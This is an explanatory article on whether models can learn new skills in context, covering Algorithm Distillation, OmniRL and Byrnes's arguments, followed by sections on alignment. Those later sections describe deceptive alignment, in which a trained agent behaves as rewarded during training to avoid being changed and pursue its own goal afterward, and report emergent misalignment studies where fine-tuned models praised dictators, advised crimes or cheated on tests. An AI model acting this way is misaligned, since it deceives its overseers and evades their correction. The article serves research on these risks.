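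The need to write tokens limits how much a model can carry forward in this way. Results from the last layers can reach the first layers of the next pass only as a written token, which is a word or piece of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 16.6 bits. The 2013 Q-network had about 680,000 weights. At 16 bits each, writing them all out once would take roughly 650,000 tokens. Nearly all the weights change with every update, so writing them out for a million updates would take about 650 billion tokens. A sensible model would write notes instead, since a few good sentences can replace a great many weights, but it would have to find those sentences, and they would have to hold enough information.

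Byrnes thinks a language model could not learn a new field from its context alone, however much text the context held. His example is a model trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its input and has to answer hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because linear algebra is a web of concepts, such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors, and nearly every sentence in a textbook connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A human student would study for weeks, and the sentences would begin to make sense as her brain changed. The model's weights don't change, so rereading the textbooks wouldn't help it understand them. Its own notes wouldn't help either, because they would rely on the same unfamiliar concepts.

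One reply is that the model could write a better book. Reinforcement learning could train it to explain new concepts in terms that its own early layers pick up quickly, and to try another explanation when one fails. Byrnes answers that linear algebra textbooks are already written to explain things well, and that no text could teach a reader matrices, matrix multiplication and eigenvectors in a single pass if learning them takes more serial steps than the pass allows.

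Whether it does depends on how far an explanation can be spelled out in basic terms. A note can describe an eigenvector without using any new terms, as a list of numbers that a certain recipe of multiplying and adding only stretches or shrinks. But such descriptions grow quickly. If every new concept rests on two others, spelling out a concept ten levels up takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, basic pieces. Good notes can therefore replace some of the missing depth, and a model with many layers may need little replaced, but a subject that keeps building on itself will eventually require more depth than the notes and layers can provide together. An experiment could measure where a given model reaches that point, but nobody had run the linear algebra test when Byrnes proposed it.

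### Gradient descent in the activations

Byrnes does allow that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and cites a 2022 paper by Johannes von Oswald and others. The idea behind it is simple for linear regression. Start with all weights at zero and take one gradient step of size η on n examples. The new weights, and the resulting prediction for an input x, are

$$w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w\cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

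The second formula compares x with each example and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by how well each example matches x, which is what a layer of linear attention computes. The linear-attention learner in the experiments on training subspaces, which predicted x·Ac, performs one such gradient step when A is multiplication by η.

Von Oswald and others found that a trained one-layer network of this kind behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Networks more like those in use matched gradient descent less closely. For networks with several layers, the researchers had to add an adjustment with a tuned parameter to get a close match. Networks with softmax attention came close but did not match it exactly.

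Critics took this as a warning against reading too much into the one-layer result, where everything is linear and the layer could compute little else. They also pointed out that a regression prompt contains the entire dataset. By contrast, a language model shown three countries with their capitals and then "Germany" has already learned the answer in training, and uses the examples to identify the kind of question.

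A second paper from 2022, by Damai Dai and others, extended the claim to GPT models, partly by rewriting attention as a gradient update. The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it also holds for a layer with random weights, so it can't show that a particular network has learned to learn. Naim and colleagues found that a transformer's predictions don't grow in proportion to its targets, which also counts against the idea that transformers trained on regression generally run gradient descent or least squares.

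This dispute matters less for Byrnes's argument than it may seem. In these constructions, each layer performs one step of the learning algorithm, so even if large language models work this way, they perform perhaps only a hundred steps in a forward pass.

### Algorithm Distillation

Researchers at DeepMind had tried something very like Byrnes's thought experiment in 2022. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks, saved each complete learning history, and trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it:

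$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

The sums run over tasks n and time steps t, h is the history of observations, actions and rewards, o is the current observation, and a is the action the teacher took. The input covers several episodes (attempts at the task), so it includes some of the teacher's improvement. Predicting the next action well is meant to require the student to learn how the teacher improves. In the test, the student starts a new task with fixed weights and an empty history.

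In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 grid, always starting from the centre. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives a reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze with a hidden platform, and the agent sees the maze as images.

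The student improved from episode to episode in all of these environments. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, did not in most of them. In the grid worlds, the student matched the final performance of RL², a meta-learner trained directly on reward for a billion steps, and in the maze it came within 13% of it. The student needed histories of two to four episodes to learn well.

It also learned faster than its teachers, but this is less impressive because the histories it trained on overstated the teachers' speed. The teachers pooled the experience of many copies running in parallel (100 in the grid worlds), so a single copy's history showed rapid progress for little experience. In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a single-copy teacher's history, which made the recorded progress look ten times as fast. The teachers' final performance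 was slightly better than the student's.

Critics doubt that the student learned how to learn. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* suggests that the student may have picked up a simpler trick, such as repeating the previous attempt whenever that attempt went well. The critique also suggests that successful play is more predictable than unsuccessful play. If so, making the student favour its most likely actions would push it towards success without any learning.

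The tasks make such tricks hard to rule out. Dark Room tasks differ only in which of 81 squares holds the goal, so the student has 6.3 bits to learn about each one. In Key-to-Door, it has 12.7 bits to learn. A student that has learned to search the room and return to wherever it found a reward will look like a reinforcement learner, because these tasks require nothing more. Training has already taught it how the room works and what kinds of goals exist, which the teachers had to learn from scratch on every task.

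Laskin and colleagues filled the student's history with play by teachers at various stages, from nearly random to nearly expert, on tasks held out from training. The student improved on all of them until it was close to optimal, while a transformer trained on expert play mostly stayed at the level of the play it was given. This shows that the student doesn't merely continue at the level it sees. But its training histories ran all the way to expert play on other tasks in the same room, so it had seen many examples of where such improvement leads.

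The clearest evidence that a learning rule can transfer comes from a bandit with ten levers. A student network was trained to imitate UCB, a formula that picks the lever with the highest optimistic estimate, given the pulls and rewards so far. The good lever was odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. The student did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² did much worse. Even-numbered levers had still been good in 5% of training tasks, so the test changed how common the tasks were rather than introducing a new kind. RL² trains on reward, and favouring odd levers earns more reward in training. The student doesn't benefit from that preference because it is trained to copy UCB, which treats all levers alike. A network can therefore avoid learning the task distribution as its prior by imitating a teacher that ignores it.

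Unlike UCB, whose behaviour depends only on simple counts from the history, a deep Q-network behaves according to hundreds of thousands of weights that the student never sees.

Later work found that the method takes a lot of computation and is somewhat fragile. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that producing enough histories takes thousands of reinforcement-learning runs, and that the ability to learn in context can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on what is stored in its weights. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) applied the method to tasks with continuous actions, using a recurrent model that handles long histories better. It also notes that skipping too much of each history makes in-context learning unstable. Byrnes wasn't persuaded by this paper either, because none of the four students in its main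 illustration did better than the teacher shown in that student's input.

### Two proposed counterexamples

Readers of Byrnes's argument suggested two other systems that might refute it. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) recorded PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as it learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. They trained a transformer to predict what PPO would do several updates later. With a gap of three updates, for example, the transformer is given the starting policy's behaviour and has to predict the behaviour of the policy three updates later. Kirsch and colleagues call the result an accelerated PPO. They also multiplied the robot's observations and actions by random matrices, which turned one task into a great many, so the transformer could not just memorise one good way of walking.

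The student then learned, to some extent, to control three simulated systems that it hadn't trained on: a reaching arm, a two-legged runner and a pole balanced on a cart. It learned from less experience than PPO needed, but Kirsch reports that it stopped improving early and ended far below PPO. Byrnes objects that the plots for the new systems don't show how well a random policy would do, so it's hard to judge how much the student learned.

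Byrnes also doubts that the student learned how to learn just because one graph shows it overtaking its teacher on the original robot. The student had probably trained on later and better parts of the teacher's record than the graph shows. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss and then wins in five minutes with the same strategy has only learned how to beat the boss.

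Another of Kirsch's results supports this reading. Without the random matrices, a student trained on walking forwards did not learn to walk backwards, and a student trained on a single task with the largest possible gap just learned the best policy for that task. As with the scrambled digits, the generality came from varying the task, and training on the record of a learner at work was not enough by itself to produce it.

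OmniRL, the stronger of the two, comes from *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). They trained the network on six billion steps from randomly generated worlds with up to 128 states and five actions. In each world, the actions lead to other states with random probabilities and bring random rewards, and the best states are hard to reach by chance. After training, they kept the network's weights fixed and tested it on new worlds, including several classic test problems that were not generated this way.

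The table gives each learner's best score, with the number of episodes it needed in brackets. A score of 0% is random play and 100% is the best possible policy.

| Environment | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random world, 16 states | 92.0% (4,700) | 90.6% (9,700) | 95.3% (29) |
| Random world, 128 states | 73.2% (6,900) | 49.0% (8,600) | 80.2% (100) |
| Cliff Walking | 100% (35) | 95.9% (2,700) | 100% (65) |
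| Frozen Lake, slippery | 96% (10,000) | 95.6% (4,700) | 79.5% (245) |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 90.2% (10,000) | 98.3% (930) | 73.4% (165) |
| Dark Room, 10-by-10 | 89% (1,700) | 92.3% (570) | 91.7% (100) |

OmniRL was not trained on any of the last four environments. It usually learned much faster in them than the hand-designed algorithms did, but in two cases its performance leveled off well below theirs.

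Byrnes has said that such models seem able to do only things very similar to what a teacher does in their input. OmniRL is good evidence against this. Wang and colleagues tested it on a pendulum task with weaker gravity, though it had never trained on a pendulum. They first gave it 100 episodes of random play, which scored −942 on average and contained nothing worth copying. After playing 180 episodes itself, it scored −208. When they instead gave it play by their best policy, which scored −154, it reached −127.

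However, OmniRL did not take over another system's learning algorithm. It was trained to predict the best possible move at each step from a history of moves chosen by both good and bad policies. The researchers could supply the correct answers because they had built the worlds and could calculate the best moves. In their slides, Wang and colleagues list the kind of distillation Laskin's team used as ineffective for training in-context reinforcement learning, and OmniRL beat Algorithm Distillation by a wide margin when they trained both on the same worlds.

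OmniRL fits the narrow view of meta-learning well. A pendulum whose positions are sorted into 60 states, with a few possible actions, is the kind of world OmniRL trained on. The same network trained on a simpler family of random worlds scored 0% on all three pendulum tasks. The number of training worlds also mattered. With 100 training worlds, the network's error on new ones fell by only 17.9% as it gathered experience, compared with 84.4% with 10,000. With 128,000, the reduction was about the same as with 10,000, but the network needed 5,100 steps instead of 3,900 to cut its error by 80%, so its generality came with slower learning. *OmniRL*, the project's own summary, calls the failure with few tasks "task recognition", in which a model identifies which training world it's in and recalls the matching skill.

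The problems are also small. A policy that picks one of five actions in each of 128 states takes at most 297 bits to write down, which is far more than the goal in Dark Room but far less than a Q-network's weights. *ICR-RL* (2025) criticises OmniRL for needing huge amounts of specialised training and for being restricted to discrete worlds. *ICR-RL* instead uses TabPFN, a frozen network trained only on tables, to do the regression inside a human-designed reinforcement-learning procedure.

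Language models can also be trained to learn better from experience in their input. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning over several episodes of the same task, with the whole transcript in its input. With its weights fixed, the model learned from experience in unfamiliar environments about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Like OmniRL, it had no teacher's learning history to copy.

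### Stopping the record early

Byrnes has proposed a test of whether a student learned how to learn. Researchers would train the student on a record of the teacher's learning that ends long before the teacher has finished improving, then check whether the student keeps getting better, as the teacher would have. A student that learned only the teacher's solutions should stop at about the level the teacher had reached when the record ends.

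In Breakout, Q-networks eventually learn to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks by itself. A record that stops before the first tunnel contains no example of this strategy. If a student trained on such records later learned to tunnel, it would be very hard to explain this as recall.

Laskin and colleagues ran each teacher until it converged, so their main experiments couldn't provide this test, and the histories in Kirsch and colleagues' plots don't settle the question. Nobody seems to have published the test with a neural network as the teacher. The closest is an informal experiment by one of Byrnes's readers, who trained an LSTM to imitate UCB on records of 50 pulls and reported that it kept learning up to the hundredth pull. That is encouraging, but UCB is the easy case, and there may be little left to learn about a bandit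 after 50 pulls.

A proper test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher compares it with the teacher's policy at the moment the record stops, with any random moves switched off. Learners usually make some random moves to explore. If a teacher knows a perfect 20-step route but makes a random move 10% of the time, it completes the route without a random move in only 12% of attempts. A student that always makes the teacher's most likely move would succeed every time without having learned anything new.

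The teacher should also keep training beyond the cut, without the student seeing those episodes, to show how much improvement was still available. A second student could train on the same episodes in shuffled order. These would contain equally good play but no progress, so any advantage the first student had must come from the order in which the teacher improved. The researchers would also need to use many tasks and cut every record at a similar level of skill. Otherwise the student could learn what expert play looks like from one game and aim for it in the next, as it could in Dark Room.

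If the student passed the teacher's level on new tasks and kept improving for thousands of episodes, Byrnes's claim would be wrong at that scale. If it improved a little and then stopped, the obvious next step would be to vary the number of layers, because the serial-depth explanation predicts that deeper or recurrent students should improve further. Byrnes's broader argument about the set of candidates makes no such precise prediction.

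### New mathematics from fixed weights

In support of the linear algebra prediction, Byrnes argued that language models, as of early 2026, were very good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames.

This describes the models of that time, and a proof that rests on a new idea can overturn it. A model normally answers a prompt with its weights fixed. If it invents a construction and then uses it correctly through the rest of a long proof, it has formed that construction in its activations and written reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't understand any new idea in its own notes.

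Even such a proof doesn't refute the linear algebra prediction. A model trained on decades of work on a problem and the mathematics around it can describe a new construction in familiar terms. In the flattening example's terms, the construction may be only one or two levels above what the weights already contain. Linear algebra would be many levels up for a model that had never been trained on any of it. Such a proof is also little evidence about imitation, because companies now train their reasoning models heavily by reinforcement learning as well, and Byrnes's argument about Breakout concerned a student that only imitates.

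Single prompts can't test learning over years. Every attempt starts from the same weights, so unless somebody feeds earlier results into later prompts, the model is no better prepared for its last problem than for its first. A mathematician who had settled even ten hard problems would have developed new habits and a sense of which methods work where. Later models can benefit from a new construction once it is in their training data, but they will have learned it through the outer loop.

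## What this means for AI systems on unfamiliar tasks and for alignment

Developers can reward good behavior only on training tasks. A system may score perfectly on those tasks because it pursues the goal they intended, or because it pursues a different goal that happens to lead to the same actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and others, examines what this means for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

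### Objectives that training can't tell apart

The paper is about networks that training has turned into optimisers. Such a network searches for actions that score well on its own objective, the mesa-objective. The outer loop scores networks on the base objective and judges only their behaviour, so the two objectives are not guaranteed to match.

Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that learned to reach doors and one that learned to reach anything red would earn the same rewards, so the training score doesn't determine which of them training produces. If the doors were blue and the maze contained other red objects, the first agent would still go to a door, but the second would go to a red object. Including a few exceptions in the training data would help only a little. If one maze in 1,000 had a blue door, an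 agent that always went for red would still earn an average reward of 0.999.

Sometimes the training tasks contain enough information to show which goal is being rewarded, but selection can't use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the light rather than the press. But an agent that values pressing the button and an agent that values light will both press it as often as they can, so they get the same score and selection can't favor either one.

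An agent could also do well in training because it wants to avoid being changed. In another example, an agent is rewarded for reaching corner A of a small grid but wants to reach corner B. It has two episodes in training and three afterward, and it knows that going to B in training would lead to an update that makes it want A. Going to B in the first episode would therefore get it there only once, while going to A in both training episodes would let it reach B in all three later ones. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. It requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next update, know something about the training process, and expect training to end.

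### Why varied tasks favour learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied training tasks make learned optimisers more likely. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies (rules for choosing actions). Suppose the outer loop can supply P bits for N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can use f(x) of those bits to build a network that does x bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. The rest go into fixed habits and have to be shared among all N situations. The most optimisation per situation comes from

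$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

In a made-up example, building a searcher that supplies x bits per situation uses x² bits of a 10,000-bit budget, and the rest is split evenly across the situations. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, so searching supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits per situation. With 100 situations, it supplies 50 of 125. With 200 or more, the whole budget goes into building the searcher.

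The assumption that situations share no useful habits is unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges by calling this a toy model. The regression experiments do fit the model's general prediction, because transformers switched from memorising tasks to a general method, ridge regression, as the tasks became more varied. This is evidence that variety favours learning inside the network. But ridge regression doesn't choose actions to serve a goal, so the experiments don't show whether variety also favours networks with objectives of their own.

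More varied training environments should also rule out wrong objectives, as adding a blue door would. Hubinger and others doubt that this is enough when the intended objective is complicated. If training tends to find simpler objectives first, it has to rule out every simpler rival, and about a million objectives are shorter than one that is 20 bits long. Developers wouldn't need a million environments, because one well-chosen environment can eliminate many rivals. But for each rival, they would still need at least one situation where it leads to different behavior from the intended objective, and they may not know what the rivals are.

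### Whether specialisation is reassuring

It might be reassuring if meta-trained networks capture only the structure of their training tasks. The networks that learned moduli up to 20 did very badly on larger ones. By analogy, an AI system wouldn't suddenly become capable of things far beyond its training, and developers would have some warning of new abilities because they would have to supply the tasks. Cole Wyeth, who defended imitation in the exchange with Byrnes, has said that models that never generalise out of distribution would pose much less risk.

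That reassurance applies only to what a network can do with fixed weights. Byrnes thinks imitation has this limit but isn't reassured, because other learning methods don't. If no human had ever played Go, there would have been no games to imitate, but AlphaZero could still have learned by playing itself. The training distribution may also be so wide, as with language models, that staying inside it isn't much of a restriction.

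More worryingly, competence may carry over to new tasks when the intended objective does not. Every maze requires the agent to get around walls, so poor navigation lowers the training score whatever the agent is looking for. A preference for red doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't remove it. In an unfamiliar maze, the agent can also correct a navigation mistake when it hits a wall, but nothing corrects it if it navigates expertly to the wrong object.

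In a small demonstration by Kirsch and colleagues, the standard meta-learner was still good at reaching hearts in a grid world after the rewards were swapped, even though hearts now lowered its score. SymLA adapted by learning from its rewards, but deployed systems often receive none.

A system might be too specialised to make discoveries in an unfamiliar science and still be competent enough to do damage in a setting only slightly different from training.

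### The dispute over evolution

People who expect AI systems to end up with different objectives from the ones they were trained on often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people don't generally aim to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and others use this example too, though only as "an evocative analogy". How much it supports the expectation depends on which part of AI training corresponds to evolution.

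In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes splits the analogy into three claims: that an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, that the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and that the inner algorithm is the finished AI, which can run without the outer one. Byrnes doubts that all three will hold for AGI (artificial general intelligence). He compares the genome to the code that engineers write and learning over a lifetime to a training run, which puts engineers in the role of evolution.

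Byrnes argues that automated search is good for finding algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and are based on a few simple principles. He also wrote that he knew of no automated search that had designed a state-of-the-art learning algorithm from scratch. DiscoRL has since weakened that argument, though people designed too much of DiscoRL for its outer loop to count as the lead designer in Byrnes's sense. Byrnes expects very difficult problems with inner objectives whether people or automated search design the learning algorithm, and he doesn't conclude that human-written ones would be safe.

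Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a related argument that gradient descent will build a faster learner inside the network, whose abilities will then outpace gradient descent as human abilities outpaced evolution. Pope attributes the rapid human gains to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and evolution keeps only slight changes in inherited traits. Culture let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated across generations. Pope sees no comparable loss of learning in AI training that a small change could prevent.

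Pope also argues that evolution had little control over human behaviour. It shaped what newborns find rewarding, and each generation then learned for itself, sometimes in a very different environment. Evolution could not correct people's behaviour when it drifted from what had spread their ancestors' genes, whereas AI developers train behaviour directly and can correct it as often as they like.

Pope describes a form of meta-learning that would recreate the problem, in which an outer loop searches for a reward function F that makes newly created agents score well on another criterion C. If F rewards only things that correlated with C in the original environment, agents trained with F in a new environment may score well on F and badly on C. A learned update rule such as DiscoRL carries a similar risk, because its meta-network produces the loss that new agents minimise.

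One critic replied that these differences don't matter much, because many curves fit the same data points and most go wrong further from the data. The critic argued that selection, whether by evolution or gradient descent, will probably produce something that behaves badly on unfamiliar tasks unless the learner's inductive biases happen to favour good conduct. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this argument depends on how probable each generalisation is, not just on how many are bad, since training doesn't pick one at random. But Pope would need evidence that networks' biases favour the intended objective, which their general success at learning doesn't provide.

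*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account misleading about how evolution worked. This dispute matters for predictions of a sudden jump in capability, but much less for the problem of objectives, which the red doors example illustrates without relying on evolution.

### Training for generalisation

If training favours only the abilities it scores, developers could try scoring generalisation itself. An informal proposal on the forum LessWrong would divide a network's weights into levels. The network would first learn simple English by changing only the lowest level. Training would then adjust only the level above, based on the network's score on advanced English. After the network had repeated this process in German and several other languages, the upper level might help it handle advanced Hindi after seeing only simple Hindi.

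Write S for a distribution over pairs of datasets, where the learner trains on P and takes its test on the shifted data Q. The proposal amounts to

$$\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{(P,Q)\sim S}\big[\,L_Q\big(A_\omega(P)\big)\,\big]$$

This has the same form as the original meta-training objective, with a pair of datasets in place of a task. The standard reply is that the proposal moves the problem up a level, because the learner must still generalise to kinds of shift that S doesn't contain. Practice going from small sine waves to large ones might prepare it for still larger waves, but not for a new frequency. The proposer agreed this was an issue and hoped it would be less serious at the higher level. Further levels would each have their own distribution of shifts. Hubinger and others raise the same concern about a meta-learner that prevents wrong objectives, because developers might need yet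 another optimiser to train it.

Meta-learning can still be worthwhile. Transformers trained on scrambled digits learned to handle new label orders after seeing only a tiny sample of the possible orders. If the changes a system will face are variations on a few known kinds, developers may be able to cover them in training.

Developers could try to predict bad generalisation instead of preventing it. Tianyi Qiu, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained language models to predict how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) would change their own answers. For example, Qiu fine-tuned a copy of a model on slightly evil career advice and recorded its answers to finance questions, such as advice to invest everything in the stock market. The original model then received some of the career examples and a finance question in its input, and learned to give the fine-tuned copy's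 answer.

Qiu split 100 datasets, each on a different area of advice, into two halves. Meta-training used 2,500 pairs from the first half, each combining a fine-tuning area with a question area. Each test pair included at least one area from the second half. A judge model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100, and Qiu compared the predicted scores with those of models that had actually been fine-tuned. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted the scores better than an untrained model and better than baselines that used real results but ignored either the fine-tuning area or the question area. A half-billion-parameter model failed. In a separate experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model predicted well how training on one preference, such as a dream job, would affect another, such as how to handle stress.

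These tests used new areas of advice drawn from the same distribution as the training areas. Qiu also notes that a person who had seen a few examples could probably have predicted the pattern. Qiu tried but failed to reproduce more surprising kinds of generalisation from earlier research in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method is therefore untested on surprising generalisation, where developers would most need a warning.

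### Wyeth's proposal and human learning

Wyeth has proposed an alignment plan that would work only if imitation generalises very well. A person whose values we endorse consults a slightly smarter AI adviser under strict rules. For example, the person might choose a mathematical statement and have a program check whether the adviser has found a proof. Developers record what the two do together and train an AI to imitate the pair. This AI then takes the person's place and consults a smarter adviser, and the process repeats.

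The successor must be able to learn as the person does, and Byrnes thinks imitation can't give it that ability. He argues that the first round of copying would therefore lose more ability than the adviser had added. Developers could give the successor a separate system for learning, but then it would no longer be a pure imitator, and the plan relies on pure imitation being safe. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that first copies players who are nice to the ghosts. If it then learns from the score, it will soon stop being nice.

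Wyeth's answer is to train the successor only by imitation, using better algorithms that stay faithful over long periods and also reproduce how the person learns. A reader asked how any set of recordings could cover the situations such a system might meet. Wyeth regards this as a generalisation problem that researchers will have solved before any AI becomes dangerous. That is optimistic, because a recording of one month's learning is compatible with many ways of learning over the next ten years. The successor would therefore need some built-in tendency to continue as the person would.

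Wyeth estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if developers did everything right. In a later update, Wyeth doubted that the plan was workable as it stood, because pretraining can build a huge amount of computation into a language model's weights. That makes it hard to be sure the adviser is only slightly smarter than the person.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

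*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. When Betley and others presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

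In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, and in models that had never had safety training.

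The effect has limits. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each fine-tuning dataset was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12 combinations of three subjects and four tasks. Misalignment spread more easily to the same task in another subject, such as from medical to financial tutoring, than to a different task in the same subject. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and supposedly harmless course material in free answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on the insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and training on the course material gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

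### Whether pretraining explains it

Supporters of the narrow view can treat pretraining as the relevant outer loop and explain emergent misalignment as fine-tuning selecting a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of author, and a model predicts it better by inferring what kind of author wrote it. Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 against a malicious author, and a malicious author is five times as likely as a well-meaning one to leave each unexplained security hole. After five such holes, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of malice, and the model should predict malicious text on other subjects too. If the code is for a security course, a well-meaning author has a good reason to write the holes, so the odds hardly change.

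Several findings support this. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activity for features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used a tool trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data and found a feature for a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which questions would get misaligned answers.

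Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions in a model's activations that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the model without the harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being fine-tuned on. The model had also already been through instruction training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

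*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing evidence. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, directions for traits such as "evil" appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still change the behaviour of the finished chat model. This shows that pretraining creates such directions, but not that fine-tuning on insecure code works through them.

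A stronger test changes the pretraining data. Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which every task had two coherent answers, one of which they labeled misaligned. When more of the pretraining examples had misaligned answers, later fine-tuning on one hard task spread misalignment more widely. The answers had no harmful meaning, so this result is about how a habit spreads rather than how a model represents malice. In a more realistic setting, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid found in 2025 that learning to cheat on tests of its work made a model broadly misaligned. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the cheating no longer had this effect when the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the link between such cheating and bad character.

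But the idea that the model infers who wrote its training examples doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that text on relevant themes wasn't enough to cause it. The structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of a model, also mattered. Qiu reports that the effect appears after fine-tuning but not when similar examples are only in the model's input. A model that was only inferring who wrote the examples should make the same inference in both cases, although fine-tuning can use many more examples. A rival explanation is that the weight changes that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect its other behaviour.

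Good conduct can also spread from narrow training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any subject or task they tried brought misalignment close to zero. These tests used written questions and requests. When MacDiarmid and others gave their misaligned model standard alignment training, it behaved safely on chat-like prompts but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions rather than only answering.
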